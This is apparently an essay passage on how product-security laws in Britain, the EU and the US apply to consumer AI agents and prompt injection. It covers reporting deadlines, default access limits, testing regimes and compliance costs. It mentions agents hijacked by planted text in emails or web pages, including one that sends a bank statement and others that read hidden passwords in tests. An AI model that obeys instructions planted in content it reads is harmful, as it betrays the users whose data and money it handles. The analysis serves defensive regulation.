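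The British Act covers physical products and the software that goes with them. A phone maker that installs an agent at the factory may have to accept reports of flaws in it, but the Act doesn't cover agents that people download separately or use online. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* suggests that Britain might later extend the Act to standalone software. California's law covers only physical devices.

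The Cyber Resilience Act covers software, but whether it covers an agent depends on how people use the agent. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July guidance, explains that the Act covers software that users install, but usually not software that runs remotely. The Act therefore covers Comet, Atlas and Claude in Chrome. A vendor's servers count as part of an installed product if the vendor designed them and the product needs them for one of its functions. On that basis, the Act would probably protect a user who reaches a dot through the ChatGPT phone app, but it might not protect someone who uses the same dot only through a website.

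Most of the duties may not apply to OpenClaw. Orrick explains that free open-source software generally doesn't count as placed on the market unless its supplier makes money from it in some other way. Meta's Muse is free too, but Meta plans to earn commission on purchases, so an installed version would be a commercial product.

The Act lists browsers as "important" products. The maker of an ordinary product can assess it without outside help, but a browser maker can do so only if it follows an approved technical standard. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessor. An AI browser seems to count as an important product. An extension that adds an agent to someone else's browser may not, because its core function is different, even though a hijacked extension can do much the same damage.

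The Act is less clear about which attacks an agent must withstand. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that an attacker can exploit, which includes susceptibility to prompt injection. Subject to the maker's risk assessment, products should have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. If a regulator applied that literally, nobody could sell an agent that reads strangers' emails, because no vendor can stop every injection.

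A more plausible reading is that the requirement allows some risk to remain if the maker has reduced it enough. According to Orrick, the Commission accepts that makers can't eliminate all risk, but they can't base how much they leave on their own costs or commercial strategy. If the available safeguards aren't enough, the maker may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. On that basis, a regulator could stop an agent from reading unknown senders' mail and sending messages to new recipients in the same session. No court has yet decided how far the requirement goes, and the Commission has left the overlap with its AI law for later guidance.

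The EU AI Act is more explicit about attacks on AI. It requires high-risk systems to resist inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, which would include planted text. But "high-risk" mainly means uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, so an agent that shops and answers mail wouldn't normally qualify. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the requirements have also been delayed until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, partly so that technical standards would be ready first. Since August 2026 a new provision has aligned the Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026).

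The United States relies mostly on voluntary measures. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments described in *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could cover prompt injection, but a company could have excellent internal controls and still sell an agent that is easy to hijack. Microsoft and Perplexity, which makes Comet, are not on the list.

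| Measure | Does it cover a consumer agent? | Does it require resistance to prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| PSTI Act | Only as part of a physical product | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes if installed, usually not if used only through a website | Probably, but nobody has settled how much |
| EU AI Act | Only a high-risk agent, for the security requirements | Yes for high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
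| White House accord | Only through six companies' voluntary commitments | No specific requirement announced |

American regulators can still act against a company whose security is unreasonably weak or whose claims about its security are false. The FTC did so with Ring and Zoom, but only after both had fixed their most notorious problems.

### What a regulator could check

A regulator can't easily check whether an agent resists prompt injection, because a model that refuses one planted instruction may obey another that means the same thing. Checking a camera for a shared default password is easier, since the regulator can buy one and test it. Several duties related to prompt injection are also easier to check.

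A law could limit what an agent can reach before the user has changed any settings. In the Washington tests, some agents could read hidden passwords and content embedded from other sites. The law could require vendors to switch such access off by default. Testers could verify this in an afternoon with a few web pages, and the restriction would limit the damage whatever the model did. Some users would switch everything on, as those who choose "YOLO mode" do. But more than half of the British phone users whom Tahaei and colleagues surveyed had never withdrawn an app permission, so a vendor's default is likely to stay in place.

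*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets out the reporting deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act. A maker has to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. A fuller report is due within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a flaw, or within a month of the fuller report for an incident.

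OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. A 24-hour deadline would have greatly shortened that delay, but this one wouldn't have applied because the agent was an internal system, not a product. It also wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew about the breach, because the deadline starts only when the company finds out. A vendor that never examines its records therefore doesn't have to report.

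DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) argues that reporting deadlines should run only from the point when a company has confirmed an incident. The lobby group, which represents technology companies, says the current deadlines force firms to file premature updates when they should be fixing the problem. That complaint is fair for a stolen database, but confirming that an agent sent a bank statement because of planted text, and not at its user's request, could take weeks. Companies that investigated slowly would also get more time to report. Regulators could address this by requiring vendors to keep records of their agents' actions and check a random sample. An inspector can verify both without knowing how many attacks succeeded.

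The Cyber Resilience Act already requires makers to test their products regularly throughout the support period. Orrick adds that repeating the same tests isn't enough, and that makers must consider whether new threats call for new tests. This suits prompt injection well, because an agent could keep passing tests based on last year's attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones.

An official pass mark would be more demanding. To be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the attacks in a collection would succeed, testers would have to see the agent resist every attack in a random sample of 300. Someone would also have to decide what rate of successful attacks to allow, and new attacks could still get through.

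A rule against updates that make an agent less secure may be more practical. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an update that significantly changes a product's security risks can count as a substantial modification, and the maker must then reassess the affected parts. Replacing an agent's model could well qualify, since attack success rates in Anthropic's browser tests varied so much between models. If the assessor ran the same secret attacks on the old and new models, the maker would have to explain any large increase in the success rate before releasing the update.

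Update periods are the easiest duty to verify and probably matter least for the best-known agents. OpenAI can change a dot on its own servers at any time, and would want to. The duty matters more for small vendors' extensions, which developers often abandon. An abandoned extension with an agent inside it would be a serious risk.

### Cost, box-ticking and outdated rules

Before the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission forecast that compliance would cost up to €29 billion and that the law would save companies roughly €180 billion to €290 billion a year in losses from attacks. The savings figure rests on a guess about how many attacks the law will prevent. Britain's experience suggests that the cost forecast should be treated with some caution too. DSIT's respondents found most of the requirements simple to meet, but 21 of 31 had paid or planned to pay for legal advice. Manufacturers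 also worried about having to scrap stock, because the British law applied to products already in warehouses.

Much of the cost of compliance is the same however many customers a company has. A $1 million assessment would cost a vendor with 10 million users 10 cents per user, and one with 10,000 users $100 per user. Requiring every agent to pass an expensive test could therefore protect OpenAI and Google from competition, which is one of the pressures on them to improve. Simple limits on default access would be much cheaper for a start-up to meet.

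Uncertainty also costs makers money, because the technical standards that would tell them how to satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act are late. In July 2026 the Commission proposed a two-month extension for the standards due that year, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026), but the law's own dates stayed the same. DIGITALEUROPE wants the law's dates to depend on when the standards are ready. This would spare companies some wasted work, but it would also give companies that help write the standards a reason to work slowly.

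Some makers have complied with the British law without making it easier to report a flaw. Casio's new page for security reports had a form that nobody outside the company could open. Citizen's policy for a smartwatch covered only the app. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, met both requirements that Copper Horse checked, but it answered only 11% of reports within the time recommended by HackerOne, the firm that handles them. Hoover instead stopped new customers from joining one of its older apps on the day the law took effect. That may have been sensible, but people who had bought a compatible appliance and hadn't yet connected it lost a feature.

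Vendors could treat a law on agents in the same way. A requirement that agents ask before every payment is easy to verify, and a vendor could satisfy it with a stream of prompts that users approve without reading. The vendor would then have a legal defence, and the user would have had the chance to object. A better rule would specify what the prompt must show, such as the recipient and the exact amount, and would require vendors to test whether users notice when these details are wrong.

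However, detailed rules go out of date. Britain identified shared passwords as a priority in 2018 and banned them in 2024, by which time botnets could also infect devices in other ways. Consumer agents have changed far more in a shorter time. A law written in early 2025 might have specified safeguards for chatbots that could barely use a browser. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids this problem by requiring security appropriate to the risk, but that leaves vendors and regulators to argue about what is appropriate.

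Legislators can put the general duty in the law and the testable details in rules that a regulator can revise every year. The PSTI Act has roughly this structure, since ministers can change the security requirements without a new Act. They have made little use of this power. *Regulations*, the official guidance for manufacturers, still lists the original three requirements, and the February 2025 amendment it describes exempted certain vehicles.
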